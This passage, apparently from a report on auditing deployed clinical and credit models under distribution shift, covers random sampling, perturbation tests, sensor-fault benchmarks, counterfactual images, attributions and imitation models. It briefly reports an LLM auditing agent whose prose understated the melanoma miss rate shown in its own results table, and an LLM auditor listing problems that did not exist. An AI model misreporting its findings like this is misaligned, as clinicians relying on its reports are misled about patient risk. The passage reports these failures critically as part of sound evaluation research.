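If an expert can determine the outcome now, it is often better to pay for a small random sample than to look for a better estimator. With n random cases and a true accuracy of p, the average error of the sample's accuracy is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n). At an accuracy of 80%, this gives the following rough equivalents:

| Estimator | Average error, percentage points | Random outcomes with the same average error |
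|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence, 18 groups of images | 8.45 | 14 |
| FRAP, the same images | 6.53 | 24 |
| MOVAL, skin lesions | 3.9 | 67 |

A doctor could label 67 skin images in a day, though confirming a diagnosis with a biopsy takes longer. If the cases are chosen at random, the estimate from these labels also has a margin of error that is valid under any shift. An estimator's average error on past benchmarks doesn't guarantee how accurate it will be at the next hospital.

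No expert can say whether a loan made yesterday will be repaid, so the bank has to estimate the model's performance or wait. When an outcome is rare, a random sample also has to be large to include enough cases of it. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that return a list of possible diagnoses. Suppose the list must contain the right answer for at least 90% of patients in each of two classes, and the hospital wants 95% confidence that it does. By the paper's formula, the hospital needs at least 42 labelled patients from each class before it can set a useful limit on the lists. If 10% of patients have sepsis, the hospital has to sample about 420 patients at random to find 42 who have it. Halving the tolerated error in that limit takes about four times as many labels.

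Fresh outcomes and an estimator can also work together. The hospital calculates the model's mean confidence on all recent cases, then corrects it using a random sample with known outcomes:

corrected accuracy = mean confidence on all cases + (accuracy in the sample − mean confidence in the sample).

Suppose a model's mean confidence is 74% over 10,000 cases. In a random sample of 200 of them, its mean confidence is 75%, but it is right on 66%. The corrected estimate of accuracy over all the cases is 74% + (66% − 75%) = 65%. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. It is right on average even if the model is badly calibrated, because the sample measures the calibration error directly.

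The benefit depends on how well confidence distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones. The outcomes alone have a standard deviation of about 0.47 per case. If subtracting each case's confidence reduces this to 0.40, the 200 outcomes give as precise an estimate as 280 would without the correction. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the correction adds noise and the hospital should use the sample alone.

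Outcomes can also improve estimates of repair gains. When Leest and colleagues included the deployment outcomes in the reweighting, the average error in the estimated accuracy gain from repairing missing values fell from 0.47 to 0.27 points on the 12 public datasets. The estimates for AUROC didn't improve. They used all the outcomes, so a small sample would probably help less.

A hospital could run an estimator every week and collect a random sample of outcomes every few months. If the estimate falls well outside the sample's margin of error, the assumption behind the estimator has probably failed, and the hospital should stop relying on the weekly figures until it knows why.

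## Testing the model on altered inputs

Most of the methods so far use records as they arrived, so they can't show how the sepsis score would react to a kind of monitor the hospital hasn't bought yet. If the hospital can query the model freely, its staff can simulate the change by altering past patients' charts in a known way, running the original and altered versions through the model, and comparing the predictions.

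A test on altered inputs needs a standard for how the model should respond. Sometimes the original outcome still applies. A loose monitor cable doesn't change whether a patient develops sepsis, so the hospital can measure sensitivity on deliberately damaged charts. Other tests don't need the outcome, because the predictions before and after the change should be equal or differ in a known direction. Without such a standard, as when Monteiro and Loubes shifted people's ages, the comparison shows only that the predictions changed.

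### Small random noise

The mildest alteration is a little random noise. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, describe a version developed in the model-risk department of the bank Wells Fargo. The examiner makes K noisy copies of each record and calculates

volatility of a record = √( Σ (noisy prediction − original prediction)² / K ),

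then averages this over all records. If a borrower's predicted risk is 20%, and four noisy copies give 18%, 21%, 25% and 20%, the volatility is √((4 + 1 + 25 + 0) / 4), or about 2.7 percentage points.

The examiner sets the noise as a percentage of each input's standard deviation. Related inputs, such as two successive monthly bills, should usually rise and fall together in the noisy copies, as they do in real data. Prakash R and colleagues also offer an adaptive version that adds less noise where borrowers are closely packed and more where they are sparse.

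Researchers compared a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network on data about credit-card defaults in Taiwan, using 100 noisy copies of each record. With 5% noise in the numeric inputs, the boosted trees were the most volatile, 23% more volatile than the linear model. When the researchers also altered sex, education and marital status, the neural network became the most volatile because it relied more on those inputs. The ranking therefore depends on which inputs the examiner alters. The researchers preferred the boosted trees because they still had the highest AUROC on the noisy data.

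High volatility isn't always a fault. If the risk of default rises steeply once a borrower falls behind on payments, a good model's predictions should too. Prakash R and colleagues suggest plotting the prediction against the input. A single steady rise probably reflects appropriate sensitivity, while repeated rises and falls within a narrow range suggest that the model has fitted noise in its training data. Low volatility can also be misleading, because a model that gave everyone the same score would have no volatility.

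### Missing values and faulty sensors

Missing values are easy to imitate. To test the claim that the sepsis score still catches 75% of cases when one in five laboratory values is missing, the hospital can take the charts of its 100 septic patients, delete each laboratory value with 20% probability, fill the gaps the way the live software does, and count the alerts. It should repeat this several times with different random deletions.

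Random deletion imitates an unreliable data feed, but values also go missing for other reasons. The most common reason for a missing lactate value is that no doctor ordered the measurement, often because the patient looked well. A laboratory outage removes every value at once, so the model should be tested separately under each of these three conditions.

The test also can't measure how often the condition occurs, which can be found only in the hospital's own logs. Suppose the altered charts show that an outage cuts sensitivity from 80% to 50%. If outages affect 2% of septic patients, overall sensitivity is 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 50% = 79.4%, which the hospital may decide to accept. If they affect 20%, overall sensitivity is 74%.

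Sensors can produce wrong readings as well as missing ones. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces SensorFault-Bench, a standard set of tests for models that forecast from sensor readings. Its four tasks concern air pollution in Beijing, the power output of a wind turbine, the condition of an electricity transformer, and traffic at 862 road sensors. The researchers corrupt the 96 hours of readings that each model receives but not the future values it has to predict, so any extra error comes from the fault.

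| Fault | Strongest setting |
|---|---|
| Drift | Readings are off by 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Variations shrink to a quarter of their size |
| Noise | Random noise as large as the normal variation |
| Spike | One reading jumps by 7.5 standard deviations |
| Stretched time | Half of the window runs at a fifth of its speed |
| Compressed time | Half of the window runs ten times too fast, then repeats its last value |
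| Stuck sensor | The reading freezes for almost the whole window |
| Missing data | All sensors lose half of the window |

Except for missing data, each fault affects up to half of the eligible sensors. The researchers draw the severity at random between no fault and the strongest setting, and calculate

degradation = mean squared error with the fault / mean squared error without it.

A model's score is its degradation under the fault that harms it most. On the wind turbine, a naive forecast that repeats the last reading had an error of 0.389 on clean data and 0.514 under its worst fault, so its degradation, the ratio of the two, was 1.32.

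A model can degrade little and still have a high error. On the traffic data, repeating the previous day's readings gave a degradation of only 1.21, but its error on clean data was 1.27, nearly three times that of the best model, PatchTST. PatchTST had the second-largest degradation of the seven models, and ModernTCN had a lower error under its worst fault. On the wind turbine data, the model that was most accurate when sensors failed was slightly less accurate than two others on clean data. A vendor's accuracy figure from clean data is therefore a poor guide to performance with faulty equipment.

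The most damaging kind of fault depended on the task. Distorted values, especially noise, did the most harm in the two tasks with a single quantity to forecast, while stuck and missing readings generally did the most harm in the two that required forecasts for every sensor. To see why, Windmann and colleagues limited the transformer task to a single quantity, oil temperature. For 96-hour forecasts, this changed the most damaging kind of fault from missing or stuck readings to distorted ones in all seven models. A hospital that knows which faults harm a model in one use should therefore test again before using a similar model for something else.

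Most of the remedies in the study require retraining. One exception is randomized smoothing, which combines a fixed model's predictions on many noisy copies of an input. No remedy helped consistently across models and tasks. The researchers chose the severity settings to make datasets comparable, not to match how often or how badly real sensors fail. They state that the scores can't certify safety or set operating limits, and they recommend checking the results against recorded faults from the deployed system. They tested one fault at a time, so a drifting sensor on a day with missing data could do more harm than the separate tests suggest.

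### Rules that need no outcomes

A bank can test its credit model on a new application, years before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay. One reasonable rule is that a higher debt, with everything else unchanged, should not lower the predicted risk. To test this, the bank raises the debt in steps and checks whether the predicted risk ever falls.

The check on the prostate cancer model described earlier applied this kind of rule to the model's average prediction, but averages can hide violations. If extra debt raises the predicted risk by 5 points for half of the applicants and lowers it by 5 points for the other half, the average doesn't change. Plotting each applicant separately avoids this problem, but 100 applicants with 20 inputs each would need 2,000 plots.

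Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Dependence Plots*, therefore search for the plot that breaks the rule most. They measure a violation by how far the model's curve is from the closest curve that obeys the rule:

violation = the smallest average of (prediction − h)² over all curves h that never fall.

Suppose the predicted risk is 10% with no debt, 20% with a debt of $10,000, 12% with $20,000 and 30% with $30,000. The closest curve that never falls is 10%, 16%, 16%, 30%, which replaces the two middle values with their average. The violation is the mean squared difference between the two curves, (0 + 4² + 4² + 0) / 4 = 8. The search looks for the applicant and input with the largest violation, and it can also change two or three inputs together. The search needs only queries, so it works on a vendor's model. In one test it found a curve with a violation of 0.0016, while the largest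 among 10,000 random curves was 0.0007.

The researchers trained five models on German loan applications, each about 62% accurate. Across 100 randomly chosen applicants, even the worst curve for the gradient-boosted trees almost obeyed the rule, whereas the other four models had curves that clearly broke it. This is another example of underspecification, and here a test that didn't require outcomes revealed differences between models with similar accuracy.

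Inouye and colleagues applied the same search to a model that recognises traffic signs with 97% accuracy. It failed on a partly rotated stop sign but recognised the sign again when it was almost upside down. They suggest that the model had learned to detect a white horizontal band and ignored the letters. In a third example, they trained a model to predict reoffending and switched only the defendant's recorded race. The effect of time served on the predicted risk differed by race, and the direction of the bias reversed as time served increased. They warn that switching race alone ignores how it is related to the other inputs.

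Some of the errors an examiner finds by searching many subgroups are due to chance, but a broken rule is not, because the model will give the same predictions whenever it gets the same inputs. The rule itself may be wrong, though. For example, an applicant with no debt may also have no record of repaying any, so a small debt could be a good sign. The altered application may also be impossible, for instance if the debt has doubled while the monthly repayments have stayed the same. Someone who knows lending should look at the worst curves before the bank complains to the vendor.

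### Realistic edits to images

An X-ray has no debt column to raise. Examiners usually brighten, blur or sharpen the image instead, but a new scanner changes images in ways that these adjustments don't capture. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, use a generative model to show what a patient's image might have looked like on another scanner. It works in three steps:

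1. An encoder turns the original image into a set of numbers that describe everything except the scanner and, for X-rays, the patient's recorded sex.
2. The examiner changes the scanner, the sex or both.
3. A decoder builds a new image from the same numbers and the new setting, so that the anatomy stays largely the same.

The researchers then checked whether performance on the generated images predicted performance on real images from the other scanner or sex. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection of over 160,000 images. They also trained classifiers to grade breast density in mammograms from the EMBED collection. They used three network designs, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, and trained each three times from different random starting points.

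The researchers trained each X-ray classifier on only one group, such as images from Philips scanners or images of men. They tested it on new images from the same group, on versions of those images edited to resemble the other group, and on real images from the other group. They matched the real test sets by age and share of patients with pneumonia, so that a difference in either could not explain the result. For the mammograms, they trained the classifiers on one type of scanner and tested them on three others. For comparison, they also altered gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur, each at one fixed strength.

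For X-rays they measured the change in average precision, which is essentially the area under the precision-recall curve, and for mammograms the change in AUROC. The table shows how well the predicted changes matched the real ones. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of results that a test ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order.

| What changed | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple alteration | Tau, generated images | Tau, best simple alteration | Right direction, generated images |
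|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 at most | 83% |
| Scanner and sex, X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Mammogram scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower | 96% |

Generated images clearly worked better overall than the simple alterations. They even predicted that classifiers trained on Philips images would do better on images from the other manufacturer, IDC, which the simple alterations did not. The comparison is a little unfair to the simple alterations, because some of them might have worked better at a different strength. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that the right strength probably varies with the alteration, the dataset and the model.

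The correlation of 0.93 for X-ray scanners appears to come mostly from the difference between two groups of results. Nine results are for classifiers that did worse when moved to Philips images, and nine are for classifiers that did better when moved to IDC images. Suppose a test ranked every improvement above every drop but ordered the nine classifiers within each group at random. On average, it would order all 81 pairs between the groups correctly and half of the 72 pairs within them, for a tau of 81 / 153 = 0.53. The observed tau was 0.49. The generated images therefore predicted the effect of a change of scanner well, but were apparently little help in choosing the best classifier for the new scanner. For changes of sex, the tau of 0.70 suggests that the images also ranked some of the individual classifiers correctly.

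A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the predicted drop is the right size. When classifiers moved to Philips images, predictions from the generated images were off by 0.017 in average precision on average, compared with at least 0.041 for the simple alterations. For mammograms from the Senograph 2000D scanner, the predicted drops were too small, with an average error of 0.031, only slightly better than the 0.033 from the best simple alteration. The real changes are also uncertain, since the Philips test set contained only 121 images with pneumonia.

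The main practical obstacle is that the generator can simulate only scanners whose images were in its training data, although those images didn't need diagnoses. The method therefore suits a hospital that has just installed a scanner and has plenty of images but few confirmed diagnoses. Such a hospital could instead have a doctor label a small random sample, or use one of the estimators for data without outcomes. Stammel and colleagues compared their method only with simple alterations, so it isn't clear which option is best.

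None of this requires access to a classifier's internals, so a hospital could run generated images through a vendor's model. It should first have a radiologist check the images, a step the researchers list as future work. It should also interpret edits carefully, because changing the recorded sex of an image may alter anything that tends to differ between men's and women's X-rays in the collection, including how staff took them.

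### An agent that chooses the tests

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, a program that uses a language model to decide which alterations matter for a particular clinic. The user supplies an image classifier and a set of labelled images, and answers questions about how the clinic will use the classifier. Two copies of the language model then debate which performance measures to use and which of 22 alterations to apply, such as JPEG compression, small rotations and changes in tissue staining. The program runs the chosen tests, by default on a tenth of the images, and the language model writes a report. An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs about $0.50.

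Kuhn and Buettner tried it on a well-known melanoma classifier, telling it that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness reduced sensitivity from 59% to 47%. The classifier did best when the lesion was central and slightly enlarged. It was also overconfident, with an average gap of about 11 percentage points between its confidence and accuracy.

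The agent's written report seriously understated how many melanomas the classifier would miss under typical clinic lighting. It gave the figure as one in three, but a sensitivity of 47% means that the classifier misses more than half, and it missed 41% even before the lighting changed. Kuhn and Buettner repeat a similar figure in their own text. A hospital using such an agent should check the report's prose against the table of results.

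To confirm the findings, the researchers ran the classifier on another collection, Fitzpatrick17k, where its AUROC fell by over 15%. Many lesions there are off-centre and unevenly lit, which could explain the drop, as the audit would suggest. But Fitzpatrick17k contains ordinary photographs, whereas the classifier learned from images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that dermatologists use. The drop shows that the classifier does worse on such photographs, but not that lighting or framing is the reason.

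Kuhn and Buettner also report that the agent's advice recovered 15% to 25% of the performance that models lost at new sites. This gain came from retraining the models on altered images, which isn't possible with a frozen model, but it is indirect evidence that the agent picks relevant alterations. When models trained on skin images from Vienna were moved to an Australian clinic, retraining with a generic set of alterations made them perform worse than using no alterations, while retraining with the agent's selection made them perform better.

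The agent draws all its tests from a fixed catalogue, and the X-ray results are a reason for caution about simple alterations, even if the agent chooses them more carefully. If a model passes, the hospital knows only that it withstood the alterations the agent selected. Testing on a tenth of the images can also leave very few cases of a rare disease, so using all the images is worth the extra minutes.

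### The distance to a different prediction

Instead of choosing an alteration and recording the effect, an examiner can choose the effect and look for the smallest alteration that produces it. For an input x, the distance to a different prediction is

d(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ for which the model puts x′ in a different class from x,

with each input measured in units such as its standard deviation. Security researchers use similar searches to study deliberate manipulation, which Owotogbe and colleagues treat separately from natural changes such as sensor noise. For a hospital, the distance shows whether an ordinary measurement error could change the answer.

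Suppose a patient with a lactate of 2.1 triggers an alert, and the same chart with a lactate of 1.0 doesn't. The staff can find where the alert starts by testing the midpoint, 1.55, and repeatedly halving the range that contains the switch. Ten queries locate this threshold to within about 0.001, even if the model returns only "alert" or "no alert". If the threshold is 2.0, and repeat tests on the same blood sample often differ by 0.2, then this patient's alert depends partly on measurement error. The hospital could repeat the search for all 300 alerts and count how many are this fragile.

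Checking one input at a time makes predictions look more stable than they are. Suppose a patient is 5 points above the alert level, and the score falls by 3 points for each standard deviation that lactate drops and by 4 for each standard deviation that heart rate drops. Removing the 5 points by lowering heart rate alone takes 1.25 standard deviations. Lowering lactate by 0.6 and heart rate by 0.8 also removes them, at a total distance of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. The size of any change that a search finds is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction, and proving that nothing closer exists can take far more queries.

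If the examiner can read the model's formula, a program can search more thoroughly for nearby changes of prediction. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, ran an existing program of this kind on a published classifier built from decision trees. It found such changes around 258 of 2,200 test cases, or about 12%. To judge whether these were errors, they checked the training cases in the same small neighbourhoods. In 35 neighbourhoods the training cases had different outcomes, so a boundary between classes belongs there. In 137 they all had the same outcome, which makes the change suspicious. The other 86 contained too few training cases to tell. A nearby change of prediction is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

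Chandra and colleagues argue that a rapid reversal, which they call a glitch, is stronger evidence of a fault. In their example, a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They trained a model to detect breast cancer and found a tiny range in which the predicted chance of cancer dropped and then jumped back as the cells became more deformed. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this made no medical sense. The researchers found glitches in almost every published tree model they examined. However, the program that searches for glitches can set the other inputs, so the patient it describes may not resemble anyone the hospital will treat. Glitches also make searching by queries less reliable, because the halving method assumes a single crossing point and a narrow glitch can lie between two queries.

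Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much an image has changed, since a small shift of the camera changes almost every pixel. Generative models can instead produce small but realistic changes. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* describes a method that adds signs of disease to an image of a healthy retina until a classifier changes its diagnosis, while keeping the patient's pattern of blood vessels. The method needs the classifier's gradients, so access to its inputs and outputs alone isn't enough.

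The most thorough audit of this kind examined five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless lookalikes, including two commercial smartphone apps for consumers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues described it in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, later published as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). For each classifier, they trained generators to turn a photograph into two similar images, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one that it would classify as malignant. Two dermatologists, working separately and without knowing which image was which, recorded the differences in thousands of these images.

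The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which doctors also look for. But the classifiers also responded to features with no clear medical meaning, such as the texture of the surrounding skin, hair, and how pink the image was. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might have learned from many images of melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain some results for ordinary photographs, but in images taken through a dermatoscope, hair was usually associated with a benign prediction.

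In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with a malignant prediction. This could mean that the classifiers give more false alarms for people with dark skin, or that they respond to poor lighting. It isn't possible to tell which from the generated images, because the generator may change skin tone and lighting together.

To check the finding about pinkness, DeGrave and colleagues changed the colour balance of 20,260 real images with a simple formula. A pinker tint lowered DeepDerm's estimate of malignancy, by as much as 0.17, and raised Scanoma's. Both shifts were in the direction the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. Since a phone's camera settings can produce a similar tint, the same mole could get different results on two phones.

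Training the generators required the classifiers' parameters, and the developers of several other systems refused to provide theirs. The colour test requires only queries, so a clinic could run it on an app whose developer shares nothing. The clinic would have to guess that colour was worth testing, and published audits of similar models are a good source of such guesses.

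## Explanations and imitation models as evidence of faults

To test a model on altered inputs, a clinic has to guess which inputs are worth altering, and it can guess better if it knows what the model relies on. Attribution methods score how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. Imitation models are simple, readable models that an examiner fits to the examined model's outputs. Both can work from outside, but they can misidentify the inputs the model relies on.

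### Scoring each input's influence

The simplest attribution method is permutation importance. The examiner shuffles one input's values among the patients, runs the altered charts through the model, and calculates

importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling.

If the sepsis model errs on 15% of patients, and on 22% after the examiner shuffles lactate values among them, the importance of lactate is 7 percentage points. The examiner needs recorded outcomes to calculate this.

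*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time using only queries to the model. LIME makes many variations of a case, such as a message with some words deleted, and gets the model's prediction for each. It then fits a short linear formula to these predictions, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. The inputs with the largest coefficients are the explanation. The formula describes the model only near that case, so an input that matters a lot for one case may hardly matter for most others.

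SHAP also explains single predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced it as a common framework for six earlier methods, including LIME. SHAP uses Shapley values to assign each input a share of the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction.

Here is SHAP on a model with two inputs. The model returns 1 if a patient's lactate is high and 0 otherwise. It also receives a record of whether a doctor ordered a blood culture, but ignores it. In the hospital's data, half of the patients have high lactate, and doctors ordered cultures for exactly those patients. Take a patient with both. SHAP fixes some of the patient's inputs, fills in the rest from other patients, and averages the model's predictions. There are two ways to fill in the rest:

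| Inputs fixed | Average prediction, rest drawn from all patients | Average prediction, rest drawn from patients who match on the fixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lactate | 1 | 1 |
| Culture order | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, fixing lactate adds 0.5 whether it is fixed first or second, and fixing the culture order adds nothing, so lactate gets all the credit. In the last column, whichever input is fixed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each input therefore averages 0.25, and the culture order gets half the credit although the model never uses it.

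*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a version of this example to argue for drawing from all patients. That seems right for diagnosing a frozen model, where the question is which inputs the model uses. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an objection from risk management that drawing from all patients means querying the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in real data. Here it requires a prediction for a patient with a culture order and normal lactate, and the hospital has no such patients. A complex model may make strange predictions for these combinations, and those predictions will affect the scores.

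Permutation importance has the same problem. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in data that also record sex produces records of pregnant men. They simulated an outcome that depended on ten inputs with known weights. Five inputs had equal weights, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a weight 20% larger. With linear models, it ranked the inputs in the right order.

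Shuffling values only among similar patients avoids most impossible combinations, but *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains that this method can greatly understate the importance of correlated inputs. Hospital data contain many such inputs, since sick patients tend to have abnormal results on many tests at once. A hospital should therefore treat a group of closely related inputs as a single possible source of the fault, and give little weight to how they rank within the group.

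### Imitating the whole model

An imitation model can describe a model's behaviour over all patients. The examiner runs many charts through the vendor's model, then trains a small decision tree or a short formula to predict the vendor's scores instead of the outcomes. Fidelity measures how well the imitation matches the model. For classes, it is the share of cases on which the two agree. For scores, a common measure is

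R² = 1 − Σ (imitation − model)² / Σ (model − its average)²,

which is 1 for a perfect match. Neither measure involves outcomes, so an imitation can have perfect fidelity to a terrible model.

Imitations that match a model closely are often hard to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write imitations of 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. The imitations had an average R² of 0.976 but typically contained 128 terms. A human analyst's imitations had an average R² of 0.959 and 42 terms, which is still too many for most doctors to take in.

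An average can also hide the fault the examiner is looking for. Suppose the vendor's model gives all ten dialysis patients out of 1,000 a wrongly low score. An imitation without this fault still agrees with the model on the other 990, for a fidelity of 99%. Liu and Yang planted a similar fault in one model by reversing the effect of unconsciousness. The change affected only 1% of patients but moved their log-odds by an average of 3.85, enough to turn a risk of 90% into 16%. Missing this fault would raise an imitation's average error by only about 0.04. GPT-6 Astra's imitations of models of that type were already off by an average of 0.14, so nobody would notice the increase. R² gives large errors more weight but is still an average. The examiner should look at the cases where the imitation and the model disagree most.

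Correlated inputs can also make an imitation model misleading. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example in which a model uses only the second of two perfectly correlated inputs, while its imitation uses only the first. Their predictions agree on every case, so fidelity is 100% even though the imitation relies on the wrong input. If the two inputs later become unrelated, and each is positive half the time, agreement falls to 50%. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore choose the imitation with the best fidelity under the worst of a set of input changes, which forces it to match the model when one input changes without the other.

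Even without perfect correlation, a close match doesn't show that the imitation works like the original. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models of different types, such as trees and linear formulas, can make equivalent predictions but have quite different attributions. An imitation is usually a different type of model from the vendor's.

### A network that had relearned a definition

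In one clinical example, an imitation model exposed a fault in a neural network that predicted the liver part of SOFA, the organ failure scale in the Sepsis-3 definition. The liver score depends only on bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. It is 0 for a level up to 1.2 mg/dl, 1 up to 1.9, 2 up to 5.9, 3 up to 11.9, and 4 above that. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, used data from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany, to train the network to predict this score from 43 measurements, including bilirubin. The network was 97% accurate on test data.

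They then examined it as an outsider would, using only inputs and predictions. Their imitations were additive models, which have the form

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … ,

where each f is a curve that a person can plot and read. The test has two steps:

1. Fit additive models to the network's predictions using different sets of inputs, and find the simplest one that reproduces them almost perfectly.
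2. Add the other inputs and check whether their curves become flat, meaning that they contribute nothing further.

In the first step, bilirubin alone explained 99% of the deviance in the network's predictions. Deviance is a measure of misfit, and for the simplest additive models the share explained equals R². The curve for bilirubin closely resembled the steps in the definition. In the second step, the curves for the other inputs went flat. When the researchers withheld bilirubin from the imitation, it explained only 40%, so the other inputs couldn't stand in for it. For comparison, they trained a second network without bilirubin:

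| | Network trained with bilirubin | Network trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | 97% | 76% |
| Deviance explained by an imitation with bilirubin | 99% | 39% |
| Deviance explained by an imitation without bilirubin | 40% | 34% |
| Curves for the other inputs when the imitation includes bilirubin | Flat | Not flat |

The first network had learned to reproduce the definition. Accuracy couldn't reveal this because the correct answers in the test data came from the same definition, so a five-row lookup table would have scored 100%. The fault appears when bilirubin is missing. Replacing every bilirubin value with the average made the first network predict a score of 0 for 99.7% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 76.3%, roughly what it would get by always predicting 0.

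Whether relying on one input is a fault depends on what the network is for. This network is adequate if a hospital only wants software to calculate liver scores. Its reliance on bilirubin is a fault if the vendor sells it as an early-warning tool, because doctors with a bilirubin result can already work out the score, and without that result the network is almost useless.

The test can also miss part of a definition. Hagmann and colleagues applied it to recorded Sepsis-3 diagnoses, which require both a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2. Suspected infection alone explained 98% of the deviance, and the curve for SOFA was flat. Only 522 of the 28,122 observations with a suspected infection had a SOFA score below 2, so SOFA made almost no difference in these data. Additive models also can't fully represent rules that combine inputs. For example, the kidney score is the higher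 of two scores, and the best imitation of it explained 95% of the deviance.

A hospital could run the same test on a vendor's sepsis score using its stored inputs and scores, before it has any outcome data. If a model using only orders for cultures and antibiotics reproduced most of the score, the hospital would have good reason to suspect that the alerts flag patients its doctors already think have sepsis.

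### Planting a fault to test the explanations

Hagmann and colleagues knew what they were looking for. To test whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for, researchers plant a fault in a model, as they do when testing subgroup searches.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on photographs in which every bird was set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it was 97% accurate on pictures with no animal in them. Attributions, including those from LIME and SHAP, highlighted the background. But when the researchers instead mislabelled 10% of the training photographs, the attributions for the mislabelled pictures looked much like those from a correctly trained model. The researchers also asked 54 people to judge whether various models were fit to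 sell. The participants relied mostly on the predictions, even though they could also see the attributions, and some recommended the model that used backgrounds.

A second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), was more discouraging. It trained models on hand X-rays in which a hospital tag gave away the age group, then scored how closely each attribution resembled one that highlighted only the tag. Depending on the method, the average score was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag, but still 0.46 to 0.61 for sound models that ignored it. An examiner who saw the tag highlighted could easily mistake a sound model for a faulty one. A likely reason is that attributions tend to highlight conspicuous features whether or not they help with the task, as *Feature salience* (2026) found in tests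 with watermarks and changes in lightness.

All the methods performed poorly on a third kind of planted clue, a blurred background. In a test with 200 people, explanations led participants to clearly reject a faulty model only when they knew in advance what the fault might be. Even then, only one method had this effect, and it needs access to the model's internals.

Some newer results are better. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut in training images at 11 rates from 0% to 100%. As the models relied more on the shortcut, the method's scores for real image features fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. But a hospital with one frozen model has only one score and no series to compare it with.

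Liu and Yang ran the closest test to a hospital's situation. They planted one fault in each of 24 stroke models and mixed these with 8 clean ones. Each fault was a group of patients given wrongly low risks, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times using only queries. It found the fault in 69 of 72 audits of faulty models, and listed it first in 68 of them. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A script the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of fault found all 24.

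The language model reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a predefined test. Most of the failed reports described a real but small problem. For 15% of the checkable reports, the program found no trace of the problem. The language model listed an average of 17 problems for clean models and 10 for faulty ones, so the length of the list could not be used to tell whether a model was sound. The instructions named the three kinds of fault to look for. It is still unknown whether the language model would find a kind that nobody had mentioned, which is where it would be more useful than a script.

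### When an explanation rules anything out

Some of these disappointments have a mathematical explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person learns from an explanation after already seeing the prediction. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model could behave on a random sample of cases. This is a very low bar, but SHAP fails it for decision trees of unlimited depth. The argument runs roughly as follows:

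1. The SHAP scores for a patient depend only on the model's average prediction and its predictions for inputs that share at least one exact value with that patient.
2. If the inputs are continuous measurements, a random sample of other patients almost certainly contains nobody who shares an exact value.
3. A deep enough tree can isolate each of those other patients in a tiny region and give them any prediction, while leaving the first patient's SHAP scores unchanged.

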